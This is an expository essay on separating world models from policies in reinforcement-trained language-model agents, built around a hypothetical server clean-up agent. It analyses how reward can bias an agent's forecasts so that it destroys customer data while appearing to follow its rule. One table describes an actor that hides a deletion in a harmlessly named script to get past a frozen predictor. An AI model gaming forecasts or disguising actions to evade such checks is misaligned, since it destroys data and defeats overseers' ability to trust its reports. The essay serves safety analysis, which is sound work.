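# Whether World Model and Policy Can Be Separated in Language-Model Agents

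## World model and policy in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in steps. The model writes an action, usually a call to a software tool. A surrounding program executes the call and adds the result to the model's text, which the model reads before writing its next action. Coding assistants and automated system administrators work this way. The agent's *world model* is whatever in it predicts the state of the world and the effects of possible actions. Its *policy* is the mapping from what it has seen to the probabilities of its next actions. One network usually supplies both, and developers then train it by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded actions more probable. Separating the world model from the policy would mean keeping that reward from influencing the predictions.

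### One network read in two ways

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then updates that list layer by layer, adding information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. In the first phase of training, developers feed the model passages of text and adjust its parameters, or weights, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

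Consider an agent that manages a company's storage server. A clean-up command would free disk space, but the agent is allowed to run it only if the agent predicts that no customer data will be lost. In training, the agent gets a higher reward when the command runs. One episode is a single string of tokens: the task, the server's report that the disk is 97% full, the agent's request for a list of old folders, the list, the agent's written forecast of what the clean-up would delete, the command, and the server's response. The tokens that the environment returns are *observation tokens*, and those that the agent writes, including its reasoning, are *action tokens*.

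Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes such a string as g, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on, where g is the task, each o an observation and each a an action. Let h be the history so far. The chain rule of probability then splits the joint probability of the next action a and the observation o′ that follows it:

P(a, o′ | h, g) = P(a | h, g) × P(o′ | h, a, g)

The first factor is a policy, and the second is a world model because it predicts what the environment will return if the agent takes action a. A network that learns to predict every token of such strings learns both factors with one set of weights and one objective. While the agent runs, the surrounding program separates the two roles by stopping the network at the end of each command and inserting the server's real reply. Without that stop, the network would write a plausible reply of its own. *From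 Tokens to States* (2026) goes further and treats every next token as an action, which makes the model both world simulator and agent.

Some developers use a language model only as a predictor. In an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), an agent runs a Python script, and the model must infer from the array sizes that the script will run out of memory, then produce the error message. A trained policy can also serve as a predictor. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fed their agents the states that the environment had actually returned and measured the entropy, or spread, of the model's probabilities at each token. They take low entropy as a sign of a better world model, though an imperfect one, because a network can also be confident and wrong.

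A network can predict plausible text without predicting an action's consequences. Zhu warns that ordinary language-model training does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over many steps. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the state of a system without producing any informative output. If the server answers the clean-up command with an empty line, a network can predict that line perfectly and carry no information about whether the command deleted customer records along with the old logs. Applying the rule requires predicting the state of the disk, which the next observation may not reveal.

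Classical model-based agents use separate networks for predicting and acting. In Dreamer, one of the systems Zhu describes, a dynamics model learns from recorded experience how a compressed representation of the scene changes with each action, and its loss includes the error in reconstructing observations. A second network, the actor, learns from the predicted reward on trajectories that the dynamics model simulates. The actor's loss changes only the actor's weights, so no prediction becomes more probable merely because it increases the actor's reward. The division is looser in designs that train the dynamics model on rewards and values without full reconstruction, because what the model represents then depends on the task. Most language-model agents start without this division.

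### What reinforcement learning changes

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) describes the procedure as a loop that samples several responses from the model, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable. In the textbook form given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), each adjustment is the direction in parameter space that makes an action more probable, multiplied by a score for how good the action was.

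Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for reasoning tasks, scores each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies equally to every token of the answer.

Suppose the clean-up agent makes eight attempts. In five, it writes that no customer data will be lost, runs the command and receives a reward of 1. In the other three, it forecasts a loss, stops and receives 0. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the first five attempts get an advantage of about +0.77 and the other three about −1.29. Training therefore raises the probability of every token in the five attempts, including the forecast. The calculation does not compare any forecast with the contents of the disk.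 A reward that deducted points for lost data would have the opposite effect, but only for losses that the scoring program detects.

Training of this kind largely redistributes probability among responses the model could already produce. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for reproducing one film quotation exactly. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of writing it succeeded after some 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit for near misses can overcome this limit. If the same holds for forecasts, training is most likely to distort those the model is already unsure about. It can reinforce the clean-up agent's false forecast that "no data will be lost" if the agent already writes this in some of its samples, but a forecast the agent almost never writes will seldom be rewarded.

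### Masked observations and the KL anchor

The update leaves out the observation tokens, which the environment returns and which make up much of the trajectory. In Lambert's derivation, the log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the policy's log-probabilities for the actions, the environment's log-probabilities for what it returned, and a term for the starting point. The environment's terms don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. The network also assigns probabilities to observation tokens, but the derivation doesn't use them. Training code therefore *masks* these tokens, giving them zero weight in the loss.

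There are also practical reasons to mask observation tokens from the loss. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training models to query databases, masks the rows a query returns so that the model doesn't memorise them and so that tokens it never chose don't corrupt the gradient. The model can still see the rows as context for its later actions. Early evidence for masking came from search agents. *Search-R1* (2025) reports steadier training and better answers with the mask. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a three-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 36.07 over seven question-answering datasets with the mask and 34.53 without it, a modest gap that was absent in two of the datasets. Both comparisons concern answer quality, not how well the network still predicts what a search will return. Some developers put observation tokens back into the loss for the sake of that prediction.

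With the mask in place, the reward does not directly train the clean-up agent's probabilities for the server's replies. It can still change them, because the same weights also compute the agent's actions. The mask does not cover the forecast that the agent writes before acting, because the forecast consists of action tokens. The reward therefore affects the forecast as directly as it affects the command.

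Another restraint is the *KL anchor*. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*, and penalise the trained model for diverging from it. If P is the trained model's distribution over outputs x and Q is the reference model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the trained model often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward, and there is an exact formula for the distribution that maximises expected reward minus the weighted penalty.

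Suppose a forecast has only two possible wordings, "no loss" and "loss". Moving the probability of "no loss" from 0.6 to 0.9 gives a divergence of about 0.23, while moving it from 0.05 to 0.9 gives about 2.38, roughly ten times as much. An anchor therefore imposes a large penalty for reversing a confident forecast, but a fairly small one for making a doubtful forecast more confident in the convenient direction.

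The anchor also usually applies only to text that the model itself has generated, because trainers estimate the divergence on that text. *R1-Searcher* (2025), another search agent, masks retrieved documents out of a loss that includes the KL term, so its anchor does not keep the model's predictions of those documents from changing. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to reasoning training, where many implementations switch them off.

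### Three senses of insulation

A rule such as "do not destroy customer data" prevents data loss only when the agent predicts the loss. Suppose that ten in every hundred clean-ups would destroy customer records and that the agent foresees nine of the ten. If it follows the rule, it will still run the one it didn't foresee. If training for reward leaves it foreseeing only three, it will run the other seven, even though it has followed the rule every time. This kind of failure is also hard to spot, because the log won't show a forecast of loss followed by the command, as it would if the agent had broken the rule.

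That is the case for insulation, but the word covers three different properties. *Insulation of weights* means that the parameters that carry the predictions receive no update from the reward. *Insulation of content* means that the predictions stay as accurate as they would have been without training for reward. *Insulation of use* means that the agent's choices still depend on those predictions after training. The clean-up agent can have some of these without the others:

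| What happens to the clean-up agent | Weights | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, frozen predictor forecasts the losses. The actor learns to hide the deletion in a script with a harmless name, gets a clean forecast and proceeds. | holds | fails | holds |
| The frozen predictor correctly forecasts a loss. The actor has learned to run the command whatever the forecast. | holds | holds | fails |
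| One shared network trains in an environment that detects and penalises every lost record. Its weights change, its forecasts stay accurate, and it stops when they are bad. | fails | holds | holds |
| One shared network trains for running the command. Its forecasts drift towards "no loss", and it goes on obeying them. | fails | fails | holds |

The hidden deletion shows why freezing the predictor is not enough to keep its predictions accurate. A prediction depends on the predictor's input as well as its weights, and here the actor writes the input. A test on a fixed list of commands would not detect the loss of accuracy, because the frozen predictor's answers to that list cannot change. The loss appears only on the commands that the trained actor submits.

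Each kind of insulation requires different evidence. An engineer can establish insulation of weights by reading the training code. Testing insulation of content requires cases with known outcomes and a comparison with a model not trained for reward. Testing insulation of use requires changing the prediction and checking whether the action changes with it.

### Probes

The written forecast is the easiest prediction to read but also the most exposed to reward, so researchers also look at the activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an influential early example. They trained linear classifiers on different layers of a network, separately from the network, to see how much information a classifier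 could read from each layer. For the clean-up agent, a researcher would collect activations from many commands, label each by whether the command lost data, fit the classifier, and apply it just before the agent acts.

The same survey explains that a probe can fail to find information the network has, because the information may be in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode. A probe's success can also be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had classified statements about common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. The probes had evidently found something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences.

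Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling a representation belief-like. It should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the answer, coherent across negations and rephrasings, and uniform across subjects, and the network should use it in producing its output. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy on a labelled dataset is the easiest to check. The only requirement that a probe cannot test by itself is whether the network uses the representation.

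Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested directly whether a language model uses the information a truth probe reads from its activations. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive and had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, they made two separate rankings of the features, one by how closely they aligned with the probe and the other by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

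The flips went almost entirely from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts, so the shared features steered the answer without making it more honest. This result comes from one probe on one mid-sized model in an artificial task, and the percentages may not carry over to agents, but the distinction between having information and acting on it does. If a probe detects "customer data will be lost" in the clean-up agent's activations, that is evidence that the information survived training. To learn whether it still restrains the agent, a researcher has to alter that representation and see whether the command runs.

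## What a policy reveals about the beliefs behind it

Probes require access to a network's activations. An older approach, from economics and decision theory, infers what an agent expects from its choices alone. A developer could use it to compare the clean-up agent's predictions before and after reinforcement learning. The method works for agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, provided the observer knows which goal the agent is pursuing. Otherwise, the same choices fit many different beliefs.

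### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of every transition probability, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. An outsider can calculate these estimates from the agent's policy alone.

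The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, and its deterministic policy maps the history so far and a goal to an action. The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. These can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, where achieving any one is enough. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

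The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that its regret, or shortfall from the best possible performance, is bounded. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The condition does not restrict how developers build or train the agent.

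Suppose that the clean-up command destroys customer records on 10% of its runs, on a test server that can always restore them. (A deletion with no backup would break the assumption that every state is reachable from every other.) A researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- take action A first, then run the command 20 times with at most k losses;
- take action B first, then run the command 20 times with more than k losses.

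The agent's first action commits it to one alternative, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. At k = 1, the chance of at most one loss is 39%, so a perfect agent takes action B. At k = 2, the chance of at most two losses is 68%, so it takes action A. The agent switches at the median number of losses, and dividing 2 by 20 gives the correct probability, 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.2 must also switch at k = 2, because at every k the less likely alternative has under 80% of the other's chance of success. Less competent agents may switch too early or too late. The researcher needs only the first action each time, so the command never has to run.

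Writing P for the true transition probability and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). A goal with twenty attempts has a depth of 41, so the bound for a perfect agent in the example is about 0.067. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a depth of about 1,800. An agent with only a tenth of the best policy's success rate can reach the same bound, but needs goals about ten times as deep.

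The bound is weak for rare events. If the command destroys records once in a thousand runs, the bound at depth 41 is about 0.007, seven times that probability. An agent can therefore meet the condition while treating such losses as impossible.

Agents that are competent only at one-step goals need no world model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals puts no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. To succeed in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

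They also tested the recovery procedure on small simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. When the agents had learned from 500 steps of experience, the average error was about 0.16 even for the deepest goals. After 10,000 steps it was about 0.03. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, yet the estimates were good on average. However, these agents had explicit world models and planned with them. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that an agent without an explicit model would acquire one.

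The theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities because its competence condition excludes agents whose errors hurt their performance too much. A developer who suspects that reward has distorted the clean-up agent's forecasts wants the agent's own probabilities instead. For this purpose, Richens and colleagues describe a variant that measures competence against the agent's own world model, so the same procedure returns that model, including its mistakes. The variant assumes that the agent has a world model and acts almost consistently with it.

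### Hidden states and resets

Real agents rarely see the full state of their environment. The clean-up agent, for example, reads the server's replies but not the disk. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such environments and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every pair of alternatives, and its choices would reveal nothing about its beliefs.

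The extension holds even if all states look the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Nayebi (2026) explains in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that this is because different hidden dynamics can produce identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. However, Nayebi proves that low regret does require a memory that distinguishes between histories with clearly different prospects.

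Goyal and Yadav prove in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of what it will observe, even when states are hidden. They recover this model by restarting episodes, which lets a researcher recreate a history and question the agent about it repeatedly. Accepting a history that leaves the agent in nearly the same state of belief, rather than requiring an exact match, adds a small, bounded error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

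Engineers can reset a test server by restoring a snapshot, so this setting is closer to the clean-up agent's. The guarantee still covers only observations, so the model can omit a silent deletion unless some later reply, such as an error when the agent tries to open a customer's file, would reveal it.

### One switching point, many beliefs

In all of these proofs, the researcher sets the goal and knows what counts as success. A simple bet shows what happens without that knowledge. One bet pays 50 if an event happens, and its rival pays y if the event does not happen. A researcher raises y from zero and finds that the agent switches to the rival at y = 5.56. If p is the agent's probability for the event and the agent values money as stated, the two bets are equally good at that point:

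50p = 5.56(1 − p), so p = 0.1

An agent that believes p = 0.5 but values the first prize at 1/9 of its stated amount switches at the same point, since 50/9 ≈ 5.56. So does an agent that believes p = 0.9 and values the first prize at 1/81 of its stated amount. If an agent values the first prize at a fraction v of its stated amount, the switching point shows only that v × p/(1 − p) = 1/9. Repeating the experiment with a first prize of 100 doesn't distinguish the three agents, because the switching point doubles for all of them.

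The clean-up agent presents the same problem. Suppose the agent gains 1 from running the command and loses c if records are lost, so it runs the command when p × c is below 1, where p is its forecast probability of loss. Before training, p is 20% and c is 10, so it does not run the command. After training, it does. Either of two changes would produce the same log of commands. The forecast may have fallen to 5% while c stayed at 10, which would be a failure of insulation of content, or the forecast may still be 20% while c has fallen to zero, which would be a failure of insulation of use.

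In Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, an agent's preferences determine a unique probability for each event if they satisfy certain axioms. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this uniqueness depends on an implicit assumption that a prize is worth the same to the agent whichever event delivers it. An agent that values a prize less only when a particular event happens violates this assumption.

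Richard Jeffrey's theory, developed in *The Logic of Decision*, gives both a probability P and a desirability V to every proposition, such as "the clean-up destroys records". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out the conditions under which preferences have such a representation and how far it is unique. In general it is not. Any P and V can be replaced by

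P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d) and V′(X) = (aV(X) + b)/(cV(X) + d)

without changing which propositions the agent prefers. Here a, b, c and d are constants with ad − bc greater than zero, and cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for a proposition that is certain.

An agent might give "loss" a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −1, and "no loss" a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of +1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1, "loss" gets a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2, and "no loss" gets a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of ⅔. Both versions rank all propositions in the same order, so we cannot tell from preferences alone whether the agent thinks a loss is fairly likely and moderately bad, or less likely and worse.

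Some preference orderings do determine a single probability function, as *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains. For the others, *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions two additions that would restore uniqueness. One is unbounded utility. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, cV(X) + d can stay positive everywhere only if c is zero, and then the probabilities cannot change. The other is to treat judgments about which of two events is more likely as separate evidence, in addition to the preferences. For a language-model agent, such judgments would have to come from probes or from its written forecasts, which the reward also trains.

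Even these additions assume that the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses Lyle Zynda's observation that the same preferences also fit beliefs that break the rules of probability, if the agent combines those beliefs with its values by some rule other than expected utility.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An agent may also plan badly, which adds another unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a policy as the output of a *planner*, a function that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's biases and limitations, including those due to false beliefs. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can be defined to produce the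 observed policy whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. One absurd explanation pairs a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. Another rewards whatever the agent does and uses a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Both are only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also adds almost nothing to the length, so the explanation that an agent tried to protect customer data and failed is about as simple as the explanation that it tried to destroy the data and succeeded.

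The result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and they conjecture, with informal arguments, that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

Unlike a person's preferences, an AI agent's reward is written in its training code. But Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that the goal a trained agent pursues often differs from that reward, especially in an environment unlike the one it trained in. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent its goal and assuming that it does well by the researcher's own measure. This fixes the reward and limits how bad the planner can be.

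If an agent's competence has not been verified, its behaviour is ambiguous evidence of its beliefs. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that when an agent falls short on a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a false model of that environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who assumed that the agent was acting sensibly could therefore attribute the wrong beliefs to it.

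### How far real agents meet the condition

The theorem's condition must hold even for the goal the agent handles worst. Lu and colleagues prove that an imperfect agent cannot meet this condition at unlimited depth if it chooses actions deterministically from the current state and the goal. For any δ below 1, such an agent breaks the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. It can meet the condition up to a certain depth, but not at the ever greater depths needed to reduce the error to zero.

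Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average over test goals, which is more realistic. The bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities then has two parts. One shrinks as the goals get deeper, while the other depends on the average regret and does not shrink. With an average regret of 0.1, the bound stays above 0.1 at any depth. The average error can also be small even when the error is large for the one transition that matters, such as the loss of customer records.

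Lu and colleagues instead certify each transition separately, using goals that depend on that transition alone. At depth 100, their method bounds the error at 0.67 percentage points in a case where the earlier theorem's bound is 5.31. In a maze with 625 states, the agent planned well when they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, but it often went round in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones. To certify a transition, however, a tester must already have a good estimate of its true probability. A company could get this estimate for the clean-up command by running the command many times on copies of the server.

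δ is harder to estimate for language-model agents. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. If a perfect agent would always succeed at such tasks, that rate corresponds to an average δ of 0.5, the value at which Cifuentes's proof for randomising agents stops working. The agents do better on shorter tasks. But these success rates are averages over a benchmark, while δ compares the agent with the best possible policy on each goal. Nobody can calculate that policy for a real company's servers.

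### A recoverable model need not be a separate part

Even an agent that met the condition perfectly might not keep its world model in a separate component. Suppose one agent plans by consulting a table of transition probabilities, and a developer trains a network to copy its choice for every history and goal. The two agents have the same policy, so the recovery procedure returns the same probabilities for both. In the original agent, the developer can correct one entry in the table, and every plan that uses the entry changes. The copy may have no group of weights that corresponds to that entry. Adjusting the network to correct its choice for one goal might leave other choices that depend on the same probability wrong, or change choices that don't depend on it. The developer can also easily freeze the table while training the rest of the original agent, but may have no equivalent way to freeze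 the world model in the network.

Richens and colleagues state this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Nayebi derives a form of modularity, but only for test tasks that themselves have a block structure. That result concerns how the agent organises information, not which weights hold it.

Some of the information may be in the agent's memory rather than its weights. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that the earlier theorems rely on testing an agent with different explicit labels for its task or environment. An agent that has no such label and sees only its own history has to hold information about the world in memory. A language-model agent's memory includes the text of the current episode, so part of the world model that its choices reveal may come from the folder list it has just read.

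The theorem gives some support to insulation of content. If an agent still achieves a wide range of goals that depend on what the clean-up command does, its policy must still contain a fairly accurate probability of data loss, however much its weights have changed. That probability need not match the forecast the agent writes, because the theorem concerns choices between goals. Training for a single reward also does not create the required range of goals. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that are irrelevant to its goals. A reward for running the clean-up command does not depend on whether records are lost, so training can erase the prediction of data loss without reducing the agent's reward.

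## How reward reaches predictions in a shared network

Training for reward can bias the prediction of data loss as well as erase it. This can happen through weights that affect both the command and the prediction, or through written forecasts, which the reward trains directly. Similar errors arise without a reward term in the training loss when developers turn a predictor into an agent by asking it what a successful agent would do.

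### Weights that affect both

Let θ stand for all the network's weights. Suppose the agent takes action a after history h, and the action has advantage A. A training step of size η then changes the weights by

Δθ = η A ∇log P(a | h)

Here ∇log P(a | h) is the gradient, a list showing how fast the action's log-probability rises as each weight increases. Now take a reply o that the server might give in some context h′. For a small step, its log-probability changes by the change in each weight times that weight's effect on the reply, added up over all the weights:

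Δlog P(o | h′) ≈ η A ⟨∇log P(a | h), ∇log P(o | h′)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Rewarding the command makes the reply more probable in the network's predictions if the inner product is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The inner product is certain to be zero only when no weight affects both the command's probability and the reply's.

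A network with three weights can show the effect. Let the probability of running the clean-up command be σ(u + s), and let the predicted probability of the reply "0 records lost" be σ(v + s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The weight s affects both. With all three weights at zero, both probabilities are 0.5. The gradients of the log-probabilities, in the order u, v, s, are (0.5, 0, 0.5) for the command and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the reply, so their inner product is 0.25. One step with η = 0.1 and A = 1 raises the reply's probability from 0.50 to about 0.51. When training has raised the command's probability to 0.99, u and s are each about 2.3. The network then predicts "0 records lost" with probability 0.91, even though the server has not changed and the loss contains no term for its reply.

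Masking the observation tokens does not prevent this. The mask removes only the reply's own term from the loss, and the inner product above comes from the action's term, which has to stay for the agent to learn anything. If a programmer forgot the mask, the advantage-weighted loss that *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes as common to most agent-training algorithms would also apply to the server's replies. Any reply in a well-rewarded episode would then become more probable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore recommends having the code check the mask.

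The size of the effect depends on how similar the two gradients are. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the same relation for a whole batch of responses and splits the similarity into two parts. One part depends only on the activations just before the output layer. Between different samples, these activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In any context where this similarity is positive, this part of the update raises a rewarded token more than any other token. So a reward for writing "no data lost" would tend to make those words more probable in the server's replies too.

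The other part depends on how the earlier layers would change, and it can have the opposite effect. Tomihari also compared ordinary prompts and responses rather than commands and tool outputs, and the latter pair may overlap less. The effect can also be helpful, since an agent that learns to repair code may well get better at predicting error messages. The size and direction of the change have to be measured because the formula does not determine them. The formula also holds for only one small step at a time, while training takes thousands.

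### Forecasts that earn reward

What limits the change to a written forecast is the KL anchor, if the developers use one. Write π₀(x) for the reference model's probability of output x, r(x) for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty. Training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to π(x) must be the same for every output:

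r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − β = constant

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood. This description of training is harmless when the reward applies to writing style, but when it applies to a forecast, the reward has the same effect as evidence. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 for forecasting "no loss" moves the agent as far as an observation that was e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if the data were safe as if they were lost, even though no such observation has taken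 place. With β = 0.25, the factor is about 55.

The formula does protect some predictions. Dividing the probability of one output by that of another gives

π(x)/π(y) = π₀(x)/π₀(y) × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

so two outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds. Suppose the agent has three possible responses. It can forecast that the clean-up will free 40 gigabytes and run it (probability 0.30), forecast 10 gigabytes and run it (0.10), or leave the disk alone (0.60). Running the command earns 1 in either case, and leaving the disk alone earns 0. With β = 0.5, the first two probabilities are multiplied by 7.39, and after normalising the three become about 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. The agent now runs the command far more often, but the odds between the two forecasts are still three to one. An anchored optimum therefore preserves the content of any forecast that makes no difference to the reward.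 Without the anchor, every split between the first two responses earns the same, and nothing in the objective keeps the odds where they were.

A forecast that unlocks the reward has no such protection. Suppose the agent may run the command only after writing "no data will be lost", and that doing so earns 1 while forecasting a loss earns 0. If the reference model writes the convenient forecast with probability 0.1, the optimum is 0.45 at β = 0.5 and 0.86 at β = 0.25. Other starting points give:

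| Reference probability of "no data will be lost" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.996 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.86 | above 0.999 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

This calculation doesn't depend on what happens to the disk. Penalising actual losses would change that, because the exponent would then contain the expected reward. If one clean-up in ten destroys records, and the reward is −9 when that happens and 1 otherwise, the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and the forecast stays at its reference probability. Even then, training adjusts the forecast according to average reward, so its probability need not match how often losses occur.

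The reward distorts every forecast in the same way, adding 1/β to the log-odds of "no loss" for each command. At β = 0.5, the predicted probability of "no loss" rises from 0.10 to 0.45 for a risky command and from 0.90 to 0.985 for a safe one, so the agent still ranks the safe one higher. Someone who knew the reward and β could subtract the shift and recover the original probabilities. As β shrinks, though, both predictions approach 1, until no practical number of samples could distinguish them.

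All of this describes an ideal end point, and Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of a network's weights that matches it exactly. Training may also never find the rewarded output. At β = 0.1 the formula takes an output from 0.5% to 99%, but the smaller model in the film-quotation test by Clay and colleagues started at about 0.5% and never reached 99%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often give much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that the effect of β in trained networks varies from task to task. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure itself to maximising expected reward. The anchor only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune its strength.

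### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A predictor can also go wrong simply because it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. When the model then chooses a box by sampling from its own predictions, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. It makes this error because the choice of a box in its data was evidence of where the prize was.

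Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which says nothing about the hidden facts that came before it. If θ is now the location of the prize and o the result, the correct prediction is

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

summed over both locations. The faulty prediction uses P(θ | a) in place of P(θ).

The clean-up agent could learn the same error from good data. Suppose the administrators who produced its training logs checked for backups before each clean-up, but the logs don't record the checks. No clean-up in the logs destroyed any data, so even the best possible predictor of those logs assigns data loss a probability of zero. An agent that samples its commands from this predictor hasn't checked for backups, so if 30% of folders have none, it will destroy data in 30% of its clean-ups while predicting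 that it never does.

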